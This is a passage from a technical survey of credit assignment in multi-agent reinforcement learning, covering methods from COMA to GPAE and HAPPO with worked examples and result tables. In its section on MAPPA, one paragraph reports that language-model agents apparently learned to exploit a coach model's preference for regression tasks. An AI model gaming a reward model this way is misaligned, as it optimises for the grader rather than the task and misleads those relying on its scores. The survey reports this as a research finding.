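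Liu and colleagues brought this approach to cooperative teams of language models with MAGRPO (Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization). *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* describes a method in which the agents play whole episodes together, the algorithm scores the shared return, and every agent's update uses the same normalised advantage. *History Matters* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues used it to train language models together on multi-turn writing and coding tasks. A separate method of the same name for wireless networks, *MAGRPO* (2026), also compares joint episodes. It first trains the agents with MAPPO, then removes the critic, and it penalises large policy changes to keep the simultaneous updates stable.

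*DecArena* (2026) applies GRPO to decentralised teams, using groups of eight complete episodes. Decisions in the more successful episodes get a positive signal and those in the less successful ones get a negative signal. Like MAPPO, this method does not separate the agents' individual contributions. It also gives all the decisions in an episode the same advantage, so a good early decision can get a negative signal because of a later mistake.

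Another difficulty is that, when agents work in sequence, the later ones may receive different inputs across a group of episodes that all start from the same question. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a team in which one model rewrites the question as search queries, a second selects from the results and a third writes the answer. The third model may receive different documents in each episode. *MAS-OPD* (2026) makes the same point about episodes with several turns, where the prompts diverge because the agents' earlier exchanges differ.

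Suppose the last model answers correctly 90% of the time with good documents and 10% of the time with bad ones, and the two cases are equally common. The group mean is then about 0.5. With good documents, the last model's advantage averages +0.4 before normalisation, even if it writes no better than usual. A critic that took the documents as input would subtract 0.9, leaving an average of zero. Because the documents arrive before the last model acts, subtracting the group mean does not bias the model's expected gradient, but it leaves in all the noise that the earlier models caused.

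### Rewards for individual actions

Li, Ren and Yan (2026) argue in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* that this mismatch makes GRPO unsuitable for such pipelines. In their method, MAPPA, another language model, the coach, scores every action from 0 to 10. The coach receives the agent's role, input and action, along with the output of any tools the agent ran. If a program fails because a file is missing, the coach can give the low score to the agent that should have saved the file instead of the one that reported the error.

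MAPPA converts the scores to rewards between 0 and 1 and subtracts a small penalty for moving away from the original model. An action's advantage is the undiscounted sum of rewards from that action onwards, normalised over all agents and actions in the batch. MAPPA still has no learned critic and uses the batch mean as the baseline. An episode now provides a separate signal for each action, even when the team fails at the task.

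In one experiment, three copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, drafted, computed and checked solutions to competition mathematics problems. Training raised their accuracy from 49.2% to 66.7% on 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It also raised another three-agent team's success rate from 50.0% to 66.7% on six held-out data-science tasks. Both test sets were small, and each result comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run. The experiments compared each team with itself before training, so they do not show whether process rewards work better than group-relative advantages.

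A group average compares results on the task itself, whereas process rewards depend on the coach's judgement. The data-science coach scored all three agents higher on regression tasks than on classification tasks at every checkpoint analysed. Between the 11th and 21st passes through the training data, success on classification tasks fell from 56.2% to 43.8%, while success on regression tasks stayed at 87.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to exploit the coach's preference for regression tasks.

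## Estimating one agent's advantage with a learned critic

MAPPO's critic gives every agent the same signal. The counterfactual advantage Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₋ᵢ) isolates agent i's contribution by comparing the team's expected return for the joint action a with its average return if agent i resampled its action and the other agents kept theirs. An episode shows the result of only one action by agent i at each step, so a learned critic has to estimate the average.

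### COMA

The best-known method of this kind is counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. In each iteration, COMA runs the team for a few episodes, updates the critic on them, and then updates the policies.

The critic estimates the joint action-value Q(s, a). Its training target is a weighted average of returns of different lengths,

y = (1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …),

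where Gₖ adds up k observed rewards and then the critic's own discounted estimate for the state and joint action that follow. This is the TD(λ) method, and the weights are the same as in GAE. COMA uses λ = 0.8. The estimates inside Gₖ come from an older copy of the critic, which the algorithm replaces every 150 updates so that the targets do not move with each step.

A network with one output per joint action would be far too large. COMA's critic instead takes the teammates' actions as input, together with the state and the agent's own observation, and has one output for each of the agent's own actions. A single pass through the network then gives everything the advantage requires:

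Âᵢ = Q̂(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q̂(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over agent i's actions a′ᵢ

With continuous actions, the algorithm can estimate the mean from sampled actions.

Observed rewards affect this advantage only through the critic's training. If the critic is wrong by the same amount for all of the agent's actions, the error cancels. Otherwise, the error directly affects the policy update. In the two-agent game, suppose agent 2 has played L, and the critic overestimates the value of agent 1 playing R by 10 because the team has rarely tried that combination. The critic then outputs 8 for L and 10 for R, with a mean of 9, so L's advantage is −1 instead of +4. To keep agents trying every action, COMA sets a minimum probability for each one and lowers it over the first 750 episodes.

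Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, but the proof assumes λ = 1 and a critic whose form matches the policy's. Their experiments do not meet these conditions.

They tested COMA on four small battles in the original StarCraft, before SMAC existed. Each unit could see only as far as its weapons could reach. This made the battles much harder: a simple script that advances and concentrates its fire won 98% of games between five marines a side with a full view, and 66% with the restricted one. The table gives average win rates in percent over 35 training runs:

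| Battle | Script | Own critic for Q | Central critic for V | Central critics for Q and V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

The method with central critics for Q and V is the closest comparison to COMA, because it differs only in using the joint advantage Q − V. COMA beats it by 4 to 10 points, although the confidence intervals overlap on the smallest battle. COMA still did worse than the script on the last battle.

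COMA has not performed well against newer methods. Kuba and colleagues left it out of their tests on SMAC's harder maps because it performs badly there. In the 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, COMA scored below MAPPO on all twelve tasks. On a map with ten agents, COMA scored 1.3% and MAPPO scored 36.4%. MAPPO builds on the central critic for V that COMA beat in 2017, adding GAE and PPO's clipping.

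Kim and colleagues blame COMA's one-step estimates. The term "one-step" is slightly inaccurate for the critic, which is trained on returns of many lengths. But the advantage is a difference between two critic outputs, so no observed return offsets the critic's errors.

### ROLA

Xiao, Lyu and Amato (2021), in *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to COMA's baseline for a different reason. The baseline removes the average over the agent's own actions but leaves the noise from its teammates' actions. In the two-agent game, agent 1's action L gets an advantage of +4 or −2 depending on agent 2's action, although its marginal advantage is +1.

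Robust Local Advantage (ROLA), a method by Xiao and colleagues, trains a critic for each agent that takes only the state and that agent's own action as inputs. Because the inputs exclude the teammates' actions, fitting the critic to data averages over them. ROLA then subtracts the policy-weighted mean of the critic's outputs to estimate the marginal advantage. This avoids explicitly averaging COMA's advantage over all combinations of teammates' actions, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the team.

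A second, centralised critic for Q(s, a) helps train the agents' critics. Agent i's critic learns from the target

y = r + γQ̂ᵢ(s′, a′ᵢ).

ROLA chooses a′ᵢ by sampling a joint action, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the centralised critic's values, and taking agent i's part of it. The target therefore no longer reflects the team's current policy.

Suppose the two-agent game, which has a value of 3 under the current policy, is the second step of a longer task with no discounting. ROLA draws (L,L) with 98% probability from the joint values of 8, 0, 0 and 4, so a′₁ is almost always L. Agent 1's critic has learned a value of 4 for L, so the target uses about 3.96 instead of 3. An earlier action that leads to this game would look better than a sure reward of 3.5, even though the team currently earns only 3 from the game.

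Xiao and colleagues consider the centralised draw a strength because it steers agents towards coordinated play. It can do that if the agents later learn to coordinate, but until then the values are too optimistic. The draw also requires values for all joint actions, so the computation still grows exponentially with the number of agents unless the algorithm approximates the draw.

ROLA was tested on four small tasks, each at two levels of difficulty, with 20 runs per method and separate tuning for each method. In Box Pushing, where the episode ends as soon as one box reaches the goal, ROLA learned the best behaviour faster than the alternatives. In Antipodal Navigation, where each agent has its own target and its own reward, it was only slightly faster than independent learners.

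ROLA also clearly beat the version that averages the centralised critic over all teammates' actions. With exact values, that version would give the correct marginal advantage. Xiao and colleagues think it failed because the average includes many joint actions for which the critic had little data. Their comparisons don't include ROLA with next actions drawn from the current policies, so the results don't separate the benefit of the agents' own critics from the benefit of the centralised draw.

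### How much noise a joint critic adds

Kuba and colleagues put a limit on the noise that teammates cause. They compare two estimates of agent i's gradient, both with exact critics and without a baseline. One multiplies ∇ᵢ log πᵢ by the joint value Q(s, a), and the other multiplies it by agent i's own value Q(s, aᵢ). Let Bᵢ be the greatest length of the vector ∇ᵢ log πᵢ, and let εⱼ be agent j's largest counterfactual advantage in absolute value. Then

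Var(joint) − Var(own) ≤ Bᵢ² / (1 − γ²) · Σ εⱼ², summed over agent i's teammates j.

If no agent's counterfactual advantage exceeds ε, the right side is at most (n − 1)(εBᵢ)² / (1 − γ²), which grows linearly with the number of agents.

To see why, fix a state. Both estimates have the same mean, and averaging the joint estimate over the teammates' actions gives the other one. Their variances therefore differ by

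E[‖∇ᵢ log πᵢ‖² (Q(s, a) − Q(s, aᵢ))²].

The first factor is at most Bᵢ². The second measures how much the teammates' actions change the value once aᵢ is fixed. By the Efron–Stein bound, its mean is at most the sum of the teammates' mean squared counterfactual advantages, and so at most Σ εⱼ². Summing over time steps with weights γ²ᵗ gives the factor 1/(1 − γ²). This step assumes the contributions from different time steps are uncorrelated, which is often untrue within an episode.

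The earlier example, in which each of ten agents adds +1 or −1 to the reward with equal probability, reaches the theorem's upper limit. If an agent's parameter is its probability of adding +1, then ∇ log π is 2 or −2 and Bᵢ² is 4. Each counterfactual advantage is 1 in absolute value, so the limit for a single step is 4 · 9 = 36. The joint estimate has a variance of 36, while the estimate with the agent's own value is always 2, so its variance is zero.

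In the two-agent game, the variances are 76 and 36. Their difference, 40, is below the limit of 4 · 4² = 64.

For COMA's baseline, the limit is (εᵢBᵢ)² / (1 − γ²), whatever the size of the team. The proof does not use the variance of the decentralised estimate, so the same limit applies to all of COMA's variance within a state. In the ten-agent example, COMA's estimate is also 2 every time, because the advantage is +1 when the gradient factor is 2 and −1 when the factor is −2.

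As Xiao and colleagues correctly note, COMA does not always remove all of the noise from teammates, but it does when the agents do not interact, regardless of how many there are.

### The baseline with the least variance

A gradient estimate varies with the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's own action. A baseline b(s, a₋ᵢ) can reduce only the variance from the agent's own action. In the two-agent game, COMA removes all of this variance. Its estimate of agent 1's gradient is 8 when agent 2 plays L and −4 when agent 2 plays R, whatever agent 1 does. The remaining variance of 36 comes from agent 2's action.

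In general, COMA's baseline is not the best one. Fix s and a₋ᵢ, and write g for ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s). Over agent i's own actions, the variance of the estimate is

E[(Q − b)²‖g‖²] − ‖E[Qg]‖².

The second term does not contain b, because a baseline leaves the mean unchanged. Expanding the first gives

b² E[‖g‖²] − 2b E[Q‖g‖²] + E[Q²‖g‖²],

a parabola in b with its minimum at

b* = E[Q‖g‖²] / E[‖g‖²].

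Using a baseline b instead of the optimal baseline b* adds (b − b*)² E[‖g‖²] to the variance. COMA's baseline weights each action's value by the action's probability, while the optimal baseline also weights it by the squared length of the action's gradient, ‖g‖². Rare actions have longer gradients, so the optimal baseline gives their values more weight than COMA's does.

A policy network can easily have ten thousand weights, which makes the full gradient expensive to compute for every action. Kuba and colleagues therefore use the gradient with respect to the network's outputs, just before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For discrete actions this gives

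‖g‖² = 1 + Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ)² − 2πᵢ(aᵢ),

with the sum over all of the agent's actions. With only two actions, the optimal baseline swaps their probabilities. Suppose agent 1 plays L with probability 0.9 and agent 2 has played L, so that the values are 8 and 0. COMA's baseline is 0.9 · 8 = 7.2, and the optimal one is 0.1 · 8 = 0.8. With COMA's baseline, the change in the network's output for L is +0.08 when agent 1 plays L and +6.48 when it plays R. With the optimal baseline, it is +0.72 in both cases.

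Kuba and colleagues work through an example with three actions, in which the teammates' actions are fixed:

| Action | Probability | Value | Weight in optimal baseline | Value minus COMA's baseline | Value minus optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.14 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.43 | +88.3 | +56.3 |

COMA's baseline is 0.8 · 2 + 0.1 · 1 + 0.1 · 100 = 11.7. For the optimal baseline, the squared probabilities add up to 0.66, so ‖g‖² is 1.66 − 1.6 = 0.06 for the common action and 1.66 − 0.2 = 1.46 for each rare one. Multiplying each ‖g‖² by its action's probability gives 0.048, 0.146 and 0.146, and dividing these by their sum gives the weights in the table. The optimal baseline is then about 43.7.

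The agent plays action 3 only one time in ten, but sampling it produces by far the largest step. The higher baseline makes that step smaller. The higher baseline also makes the signal for action 1 much more negative, but this matters little because action 1's gradient is small.

Kuba and colleagues report a variance of 1321 without a baseline, 1015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the optimal baseline. The COMA figure contains a small multiplication error and should be 1020. The corrected figure agrees with the formula for the added variance, which gives (43.65 − 11.7)² · 0.34 ≈ 347, the difference between 1020 and 673.

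Adding the optimal baseline to COMA improved rewards on three easy SMAC maps. Adding it to a multi-agent PPO raised the win rate on one harder map from zero to 90% and improved performance on most of the four Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks. The standard deviation of the gradient's length fell on all eight PPO tasks, by two thirds on the map 3s_vs_5z but by only 9% on the six-agent half-cheetah task.

Both PPO versions in these tests used a critic for Q and no GAE, so the results do not show that the optimal baseline beats standard MAPPO. Like COMA, the method depends on the critic's values for actions the agent did not take. It needs many of these values when actions are continuous, and in the MuJoCo experiments it sampled 1,000 extra actions to estimate each baseline.

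### Difference advantage estimation

Li, Xie and Lu proposed difference advantage estimation (DAE) in 2022 to give each agent its own signal while keeping GAE's use of observed rewards. As Kim and colleagues describe it, DAE subtracts from each reward a part of what the team would have received on average over the agent's own actions. The TD error k steps ahead becomes

δᵢ,ₖ = rₖ − βᵏ⁺¹ E[rₖ] + γV̂(sₖ₊₁) − V̂(sₖ),

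where the expectation is over agent i's action at step k. The estimate adds up these errors with GAE's weights. A parameter β of 0 gives GAE itself, and a larger β removes more of the teammates' contribution. To compute the expectation, DAE has to learn a model of the reward.

Kim and colleagues object that DAE can change which policy is best. At the present step, the subtracted term depends only on the state and the teammates' actions, so it is a valid baseline. But at later steps, it depends on states that the agent's present action influenced.

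Suppose an agent can either earn the team 8 now or move to a state where the team gets 10 at the next step, whatever the agent does there. Let β = 0.5 and λ = 1, with no discounting. DAE subtracts β² · 10 = 2.5 from the later reward, which leaves 7.5, so the agent learns to take the 8 even though the other action earns the team 10. The amount DAE subtracts at the present step is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice.

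The objection is sound, but the error mostly affects the next few rewards. With β = 0.5, the setting Kim and colleagues used, DAE subtracts about 3% of the average reward four steps ahead and less than 0.05% ten steps ahead. They wrote their own version of DAE because no public code existed. In their tests, it scored higher than MAPPO on nine of twelve tasks, mostly by a small margin.

### GPAE

The Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimator (GPAE), from Kim and colleagues, also keeps the observed rewards, but its critic estimates COMA's baseline directly. The critic takes the state, the teammates' actions and agent i's action probabilities, and outputs a single value, Q̂(s, a₋ᵢ). This value estimates the return when agent i samples its action from its policy and the teammates' current actions are fixed. The critic therefore doesn't have to estimate a separate value for each of the agent's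 actions, many of which may be rare.

Each agent has its own TD error,

δᵢ = r + γQ̂(s′, a′₋ᵢ) − Q̂(s, a₋ᵢ),

and its advantage estimate has the same form as GAE:

Âᵢ = δᵢ,₀ + γλδᵢ,₁ + (γλ)²δᵢ,₂ + …

With one agent, there are no teammates' actions to hold fixed, so Q̂(s, a₋ᵢ) becomes V̂(s) and the formula becomes GAE. In the two-agent game, the critic outputs 4 if the teammate plays L and 2 if it plays R. After (L,R), agent 1's advantage is 0 − 2 = −2 and agent 2's is 0 − 4 = −4, whereas MAPPO would give both agents −3.

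For λ = 1, the proof that this estimates the counterfactual advantage is another telescoping sum. Write bₜ for the critic's output at step t. Then

Âᵢ = (r₀ + γb₁ − b₀) + γ(r₁ + γb₂ − b₁) + γ²(r₂ + γb₃ − b₂) + …

= r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − b₀.

Given the state and joint action at the start, the observed return averages Q(s, a), so the expected estimate is Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a₋ᵢ). This equals the counterfactual advantage if the critic is exact. The expected gradient remains correct even if the critic is inexact, because the baseline b₀ does not depend on the action agent i chose. In COMA, critic errors can bias the expected gradient.

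With λ below 1, errors in the critic's later outputs can bias the estimate, as in GAE. With an exact critic, any λ gives the right average, but at small λ GPAE has noise that GAE avoids. Suppose again that the two-agent game follows a first step where nothing happens, and that γ is 1. At λ = 0, GAE gives an advantage of 3 − 3 = 0 for the first step. GPAE gives agent 1 either 4 − 3 = +1 or 2 − 3 = −1, depending on what agent 2 does at the next step.

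To train the critic, the algorithm moves b₀ towards b₀ + Âᵢ. Kim and colleagues prove that, if averages are computed exactly, each update multiplies the critic's largest error by at most γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ), which is 0.83 for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. Their theory assumes that agents see the whole state during training, but in the experiments each agent acts on partial observations.

### Reusing old data

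GPAE can also learn from several recent batches of play, four in the experiments. This saves data, but the policies have changed since the team collected it. Let wᵢ be agent i's importance ratio at a time step and w₋ᵢ the product of its teammates' ratios. The algorithm replaces each factor λ in the sum of TD errors with a weight, which could take one of three forms:

- Single truncation uses λ min(1, wᵢw₋ᵢ), the same weight for every agent.
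- Individual truncation uses λ min(1, wᵢ) and ignores changes in the teammates' policies.
- Double truncation uses λ min(1, wᵢ min(η, w₋ᵢ)), where η is a constant near 1.

GPAE uses double truncation with η = 1.05. Suppose agent 1 is now half as likely to take its recorded action as when the data was collected, while its teammates' ratios multiply to 3. Single truncation gives the full weight λ, individual truncation gives 0.5λ, and double truncation gives 0.525λ. If agent 1's policy is unchanged but its teammates' ratios multiply to 0.2, individual truncation gives λ, while single and double truncation give 0.2λ. Only double truncation reduces the weight both when the agent has become less likely to take its recorded action and when its teammates have become less likely to take theirs.

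An unbiased correction would need the full joint ratio without truncation. But if each of ten agents has a ratio of 1.2, the joint ratio for one step is 6.2, and the algorithm multiplies such ratios over many steps. Truncation limits the size of these products but introduces some bias. The proof that GPAE leaves the expected gradient unchanged with old data applies only to the untruncated version, which the experiments did not use.

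### A team with one disrupted agent

Kim and colleagues also tested GPAE in the SMAX battle in which one of three agents sometimes stops. They measured the gap between that agent's advantage when it stopped and the average advantage of its two teammates. The gap was 0.013 for GPAE with data reuse, 0.0016 for COMA, 0.0014 for DAE and, by definition, zero for GAE.

They estimated that a perfect method would give a gap of about 0.063, made up of about 0.011 for the damage lost in a stop and 0.052 for the lower chance of winning. The second figure is probably too high because it attributes the whole drop in the win rate to a single stop, while a 30-step episode with a 5% chance of a stop at each step would contain 1.5 stops on average. Even so, GPAE's gap is well below the estimate.

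A large gap also doesn't guarantee good learning. COMA's gap was slightly larger than DAE's, but COMA won far fewer games, even when it used the same PPO-style updates. The gap compares agents with one another at a single step, so errors that all of them share don't affect it.

### Results and the role of data reuse

The table gives the results of Kim and colleagues' main comparison, as win rates in percent for SMAX and returns for MABrax:

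| Task | GPAE with reuse | GPAE without reuse | MAPPO | DAE | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 87.3 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 93.7 | 8.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 98.5 | 47.5 | 36.4 | 25.0 | 1.3 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 80.4 |
| SMACv2, 5 units | 81.0 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 54.0 |
| SMACv2, 10 units | 75.0 | 69.0 | 63.5 | 65.7 | 47.4 |
| Half-cheetah, 6 agents | 3463 | 3138 | 2965 | 2983 | 2017 |
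| Ant, 8 agents | 3285 | 1557 | 1247 | 1279 | 901 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 3574 | 1666 | 1379 | 1441 | 950 |
| Walker, 6 agents | 912 | 697 | 489 | 591 | 242 |
| Hopper, 3 agents | 1572 | 1356 | 1088 | 1050 | 709 |
| Humanoid, 2 agents | 445 | 286 | 258 | 261 | 214 |

Without reusing old data, GPAE beats MAPPO by 6% to 43% on the robot tasks. This comparison isolates credit assignment better, since both methods learn from the same amount of fresh data. The largest gains appear only with reuse. On 5m_vs_6m, where five marines face six, GPAE wins 93.7% of games with reuse and 8.8% without it. MAPPO, which discards old data, wins 3.1%.

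Those three numbers leave open how well a shared advantage would do with the same reuse. An additional experiment on this map answers that. Here are the win rates in percent, together with the results without reuse:

| Use of old data | GAE | GPAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| Reuse without correction | 10.6 | 34.5 |
| Reuse with single truncation | 10.9 | 44.4 |
| Reuse with individual truncation | 9.6 | 58.6 |
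| Reuse with double truncation | 35.1 | 93.7 |

The per-agent advantage and reuse each help only a little alone. Reuse raises the fully shared advantage from 3.1% to about 11%, and the per-agent advantage without reuse reaches 8.8%. Combining them, with single truncation, gives 44.4%. The per-agent advantage adds 6 points without reuse and 34 points with it, so the total gain cannot be split into separate shares for credit assignment and reuse.

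The type of truncation accounts for much of the rest. Double truncation raises GPAE's win rate by a further 49 points and more than triples GAE's. With double truncation, GAE's advantage is no longer fully shared, because each agent weights the later TD errors differently.

The method is also more sensitive to the constant η than Kim and colleagues suggest in calling it robust. On 5m_vs_6m, the win rate stays between 93% and 95% for η from 1.0 to 1.1, then drops to 39.4% at 1.15. As η grows without limit, double truncation becomes single truncation, which had a win rate of 44.4%.

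All of this evidence comes from one map, which Kim and colleagues chose because the methods differed so much there. They don't report how much results varied between runs for the comparison with GAE. GPAE's critic also takes different inputs from GAE's, so the methods in the two columns differ in more than how they assign credit.

The other tasks with large gains have no such comparison with GAE. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, GPAE wins 74.9% of games with uncorrected reuse and 6.1% without reuse, and on both Ant tasks reuse more than doubles the return. MAPPO might close much of the gap on these tasks if it could reuse data too.

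## Estimating local advantages by reweighting the joint advantage

The counterfactual advantage compares an agent's actions while its teammates' actions stay fixed. But the teammates learn from the same data, so an update to the agent that suits their old policies may not suit their new ones. Another family of methods therefore updates the agents in turn, so that each update accounts for the earlier ones. These methods don't need a separate critic for each agent because they compute local advantages from the joint advantage.

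### Updating one agent at a time

In Kuba and colleagues' game, the reward is the product of two agents' numbers, and the means start at −0.25 and 0.25. If both agents take a full step of 1 at once, the expected reward falls because each responds to the other's old mean.

If the agents take turns, agent 1 first moves its mean to 0.75. Because agent 1's mean is now positive, agent 2 also raises its mean, to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.9375. The team does not have to play again between the two updates, because agent 2's update only requires agent 1's new policy.

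With n agents in some order, agent i's update increases its sequential local advantage, averaged over the new policies of its predecessors:

Lᵢ = Σₛ ρ(s) E[A(s, aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)]

A and ρ are still those of the old joint policy π, but agents 1 to i draw their actions from their new policies. The agents after i keep their old policies, which A already averages over.

A penalty keeps the updates small. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) log[πᵢ(aᵢ | s) / πᵢ′(aᵢ | s)], which is zero if the new policy πᵢ′ equals the old one and grows as they move apart. Let Dᵢ be agent i's largest KL divergence in any state, and ε the largest joint advantage in absolute value. Then any new joint policy π′ satisfies

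J(π′) ≥ J(π) + Σᵢ (Lᵢ − C Dᵢ), with C = 4γε / (1 − γ)².

The proof starts by applying the KL-divergence version of Schulman and colleagues' single-agent bound to the whole team. The decomposition lemma splits the expected joint advantage into the terms Lᵢ. The logarithm turns the product of the agents' policies into a sum, so the team's KL divergence in each state is the sum of the agents' divergences. Its maximum over states is therefore at most the sum of their maxima.

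If agent i keeps its old policy, Dᵢ is zero, and Lᵢ is zero because the agent's local advantages average to zero under that policy whatever its predecessors do. The maximum of Lᵢ − C Dᵢ is therefore at least zero, so the team's return cannot fall if every agent maximises this quantity.

In the two-agent game, suppose agent 1 raises its probability of L from 1/2 to 3/4. Its marginal advantages are +1 for L and −1 for R, so L₁ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Agent 2 then switches to always playing L. That action has a local advantage of +4 when agent 1 plays L and −2 when agent 1 plays R, so L₂ = 0.75 · 4 − 0.25 · 2 = 2.5. The game has only one step, so there is no penalty and the bound is exact. The team's value rises by 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, from 3 to 6.

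### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee requires exact advantages for all joint actions, and each agent has to find the best solution to its penalised problem. Every policy must also give every action at least a small minimum probability.

Kuba and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every limit point of the updates is a Nash equilibrium if the algorithm draws the update order at random and every order has a positive chance. The return never falls and is bounded above, so it converges. At a limit point, no agent can gain by updating first. The penalty has zero slope at the current policy, so if a change of policy had a positive expected advantage, a small enough step towards it would add more advantage than penalty. No such change can exist at a limit point, so each agent's policy is a best response to the others.

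A best response to the others need not produce the best outcome for the team. If both agents in the two-agent game start by playing L with probability 0.1 and update in turn, they still end up at (R,R), apart from the minimum probability of L. Taking turns prevents simultaneous updates from clashing, but it does not make the two agents switch to L together.

### Local advantages from the joint advantage

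To compute Lᵢ directly, an algorithm would need a critic that can average over any set of agents. Kuba and colleagues avoid this with importance ratios. Let wᵢ be agent i's ratio of new to old probability for the action it took, and W the product of its predecessors' ratios. For every state,

E[A(s, aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)] = E[(wᵢ − 1) · W · A(s, a)].

On the left, agents 1 to i follow their new policies. On the right, all agents follow their old policies, which the team used to collect the data.

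To see why, we can split the right side into E[wᵢ W A] − E[W A]. In the first term, the ratios turn the average over old policies into one where agents 1 to i use their new policies. The later agents still use their old policies, and averaging over their actions leaves Q(s, a₁, …, aᵢ) − V(s). In the second term, only agents 1 to i − 1 use new policies, so averaging over the other agents' actions leaves Q(s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) − V(s). V cancels in the difference, leaving agent i's sequential local advantage.

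In the two-agent game, agent 1's ratio is 1.5 for L and 0.5 for R. If agent 2 switches to always playing L, its own ratio is 2 for L and 0 for R, so w₂ − 1 is +1 or −1:

| Joint action | Joint advantage | Agent 1's ratio W | w₂ − 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (L,L) | +5 | 1.5 | +1 | +7.5 |
| (L,R) | −3 | 1.5 | −1 | +4.5 |
| (R,L) | −3 | 0.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| (R,R) | +1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The four joint actions are equally likely under the old policies, so the average is 10/4 = 2.5, the same as L₂.

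The part with −1 does not depend on agent i's new policy, so it does not affect the gradient, and the algorithm can use W · A as agent i's advantage. For agent 2, this averages 3 when it plays L and −2 when it plays R, while the true local advantages are 2.5 and −2.5. Both averages are too high by 0.5 because they include agent 1's gain. This shift is the same for both of agent 2's actions, so it acts like a baseline.

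### HATRPO and HAPPO

Kuba and colleagues turned the identity into two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO. The names stand for heterogeneous-agent versions of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, and of PPO. HAPPO works as follows:

1. The team plays with its current policies, and the algorithm estimates the joint advantage Â of each step with GAE and a single critic for V.
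2. The algorithm draws a random order of agents and sets M = Â.
3. The first agent updates its policy with PPO's clipped objective, using M as its advantage.
4. The algorithm multiplies M by this agent's importance ratios and passes the result to the next agent, which updates in the same way.
5. After the last agent's update, the algorithm trains the critic on the observed returns.

MAPPO differs mainly in leaving M equal to Â for every agent. HATRPO replaces the clipping in step 3 with a limit on the agent's average KL divergence. It approximates the objective by a linear function and the limit by a quadratic one, which gives a formula for the parameter update. It then shrinks the update until the estimated objective improves enough.

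The guarantee does not fully hold for either algorithm. Both estimate the advantages from samples. HATRPO limits the average divergence across states rather than the maximum, and HAPPO limits the divergence only indirectly, through clipping.

Both algorithms give each agent its own policy network, whereas MAPPO usually trains one network for all agents. Kuba and colleagues show how much sharing can reduce the reward, using a game in which an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the first half of the team chooses 0 and the second half 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. If all agents use the same probabilities, their average reward is at most 2/2ⁿ, or about 0.002 with ten agents, which they get by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. A shared network that also receives each agent's number as input can avoid this problem.

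In the original 2021 experiments, all methods reached a 100% win rate on three SMAC maps, so those maps could not distinguish them. On Multi-Agent MuJoCo, HATRPO and HAPPO did better than IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG, an earlier method with centralised critics, and the gap grew with the number of agents. HATRPO beat HAPPO on almost all tasks, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to its constraint being closer to the theory. But in Le and Ta's 2026 experiments, which used tuned settings from a public library, the PPO-based versions were generally stronger than the TRPO-based ones.

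### Updates with outdated advantages

The bound guarantees that a full round of updates does not lower the return, but a single agent's update within the round can. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the advantages. When agent 5 updates, the ratios account for the new policies of agents 1 to 4 at the current step. But A is still computed as if the whole team returns to its old policy afterwards, so it may misestimate the value of the states an action leads to.

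Their method, A2PO, also corrects the later steps. It uses the same TD errors as GAE but multiplies the weight of each later error by min(1, W) for every step up to that error, where W is the product of the predecessors' ratios at that step. This gives less weight to what happened after actions that the predecessors would now take less often. Each agent's update has its own improvement bound as the corrected advantages approach the true ones.

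Wang and colleagues compare how much error the bounds of several methods allow. Let αᵢ be the largest share of probability that agent i moves between actions in any state. MAPPO's error term is proportional to Σ αᵢ. The predicted gain is also at most proportional to Σ αᵢ, with a smaller constant, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement however small the step. HAPPO's error term shrinks roughly with the square of Σ αᵢ, so its bound can guarantee an improvement for small steps. A2PO's error term pairs each agent's change only with its own and its predecessors' changes. With 17 agents that all change equally, A2PO has 153 pairs and HAPPO has 289, although A2PO's bound has an extra term for errors in the correction.

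Wang and colleagues report that A2PO consistently outperformed strong baselines on four benchmarks, including SMAC and Multi-Agent MuJoCo.

### How the ratios multiply

The identity holds on average, but HAPPO applies it to individual samples, and the product W can vary very widely. PPO's clipping does not prevent this because it applies only to the updating agent's ratio.

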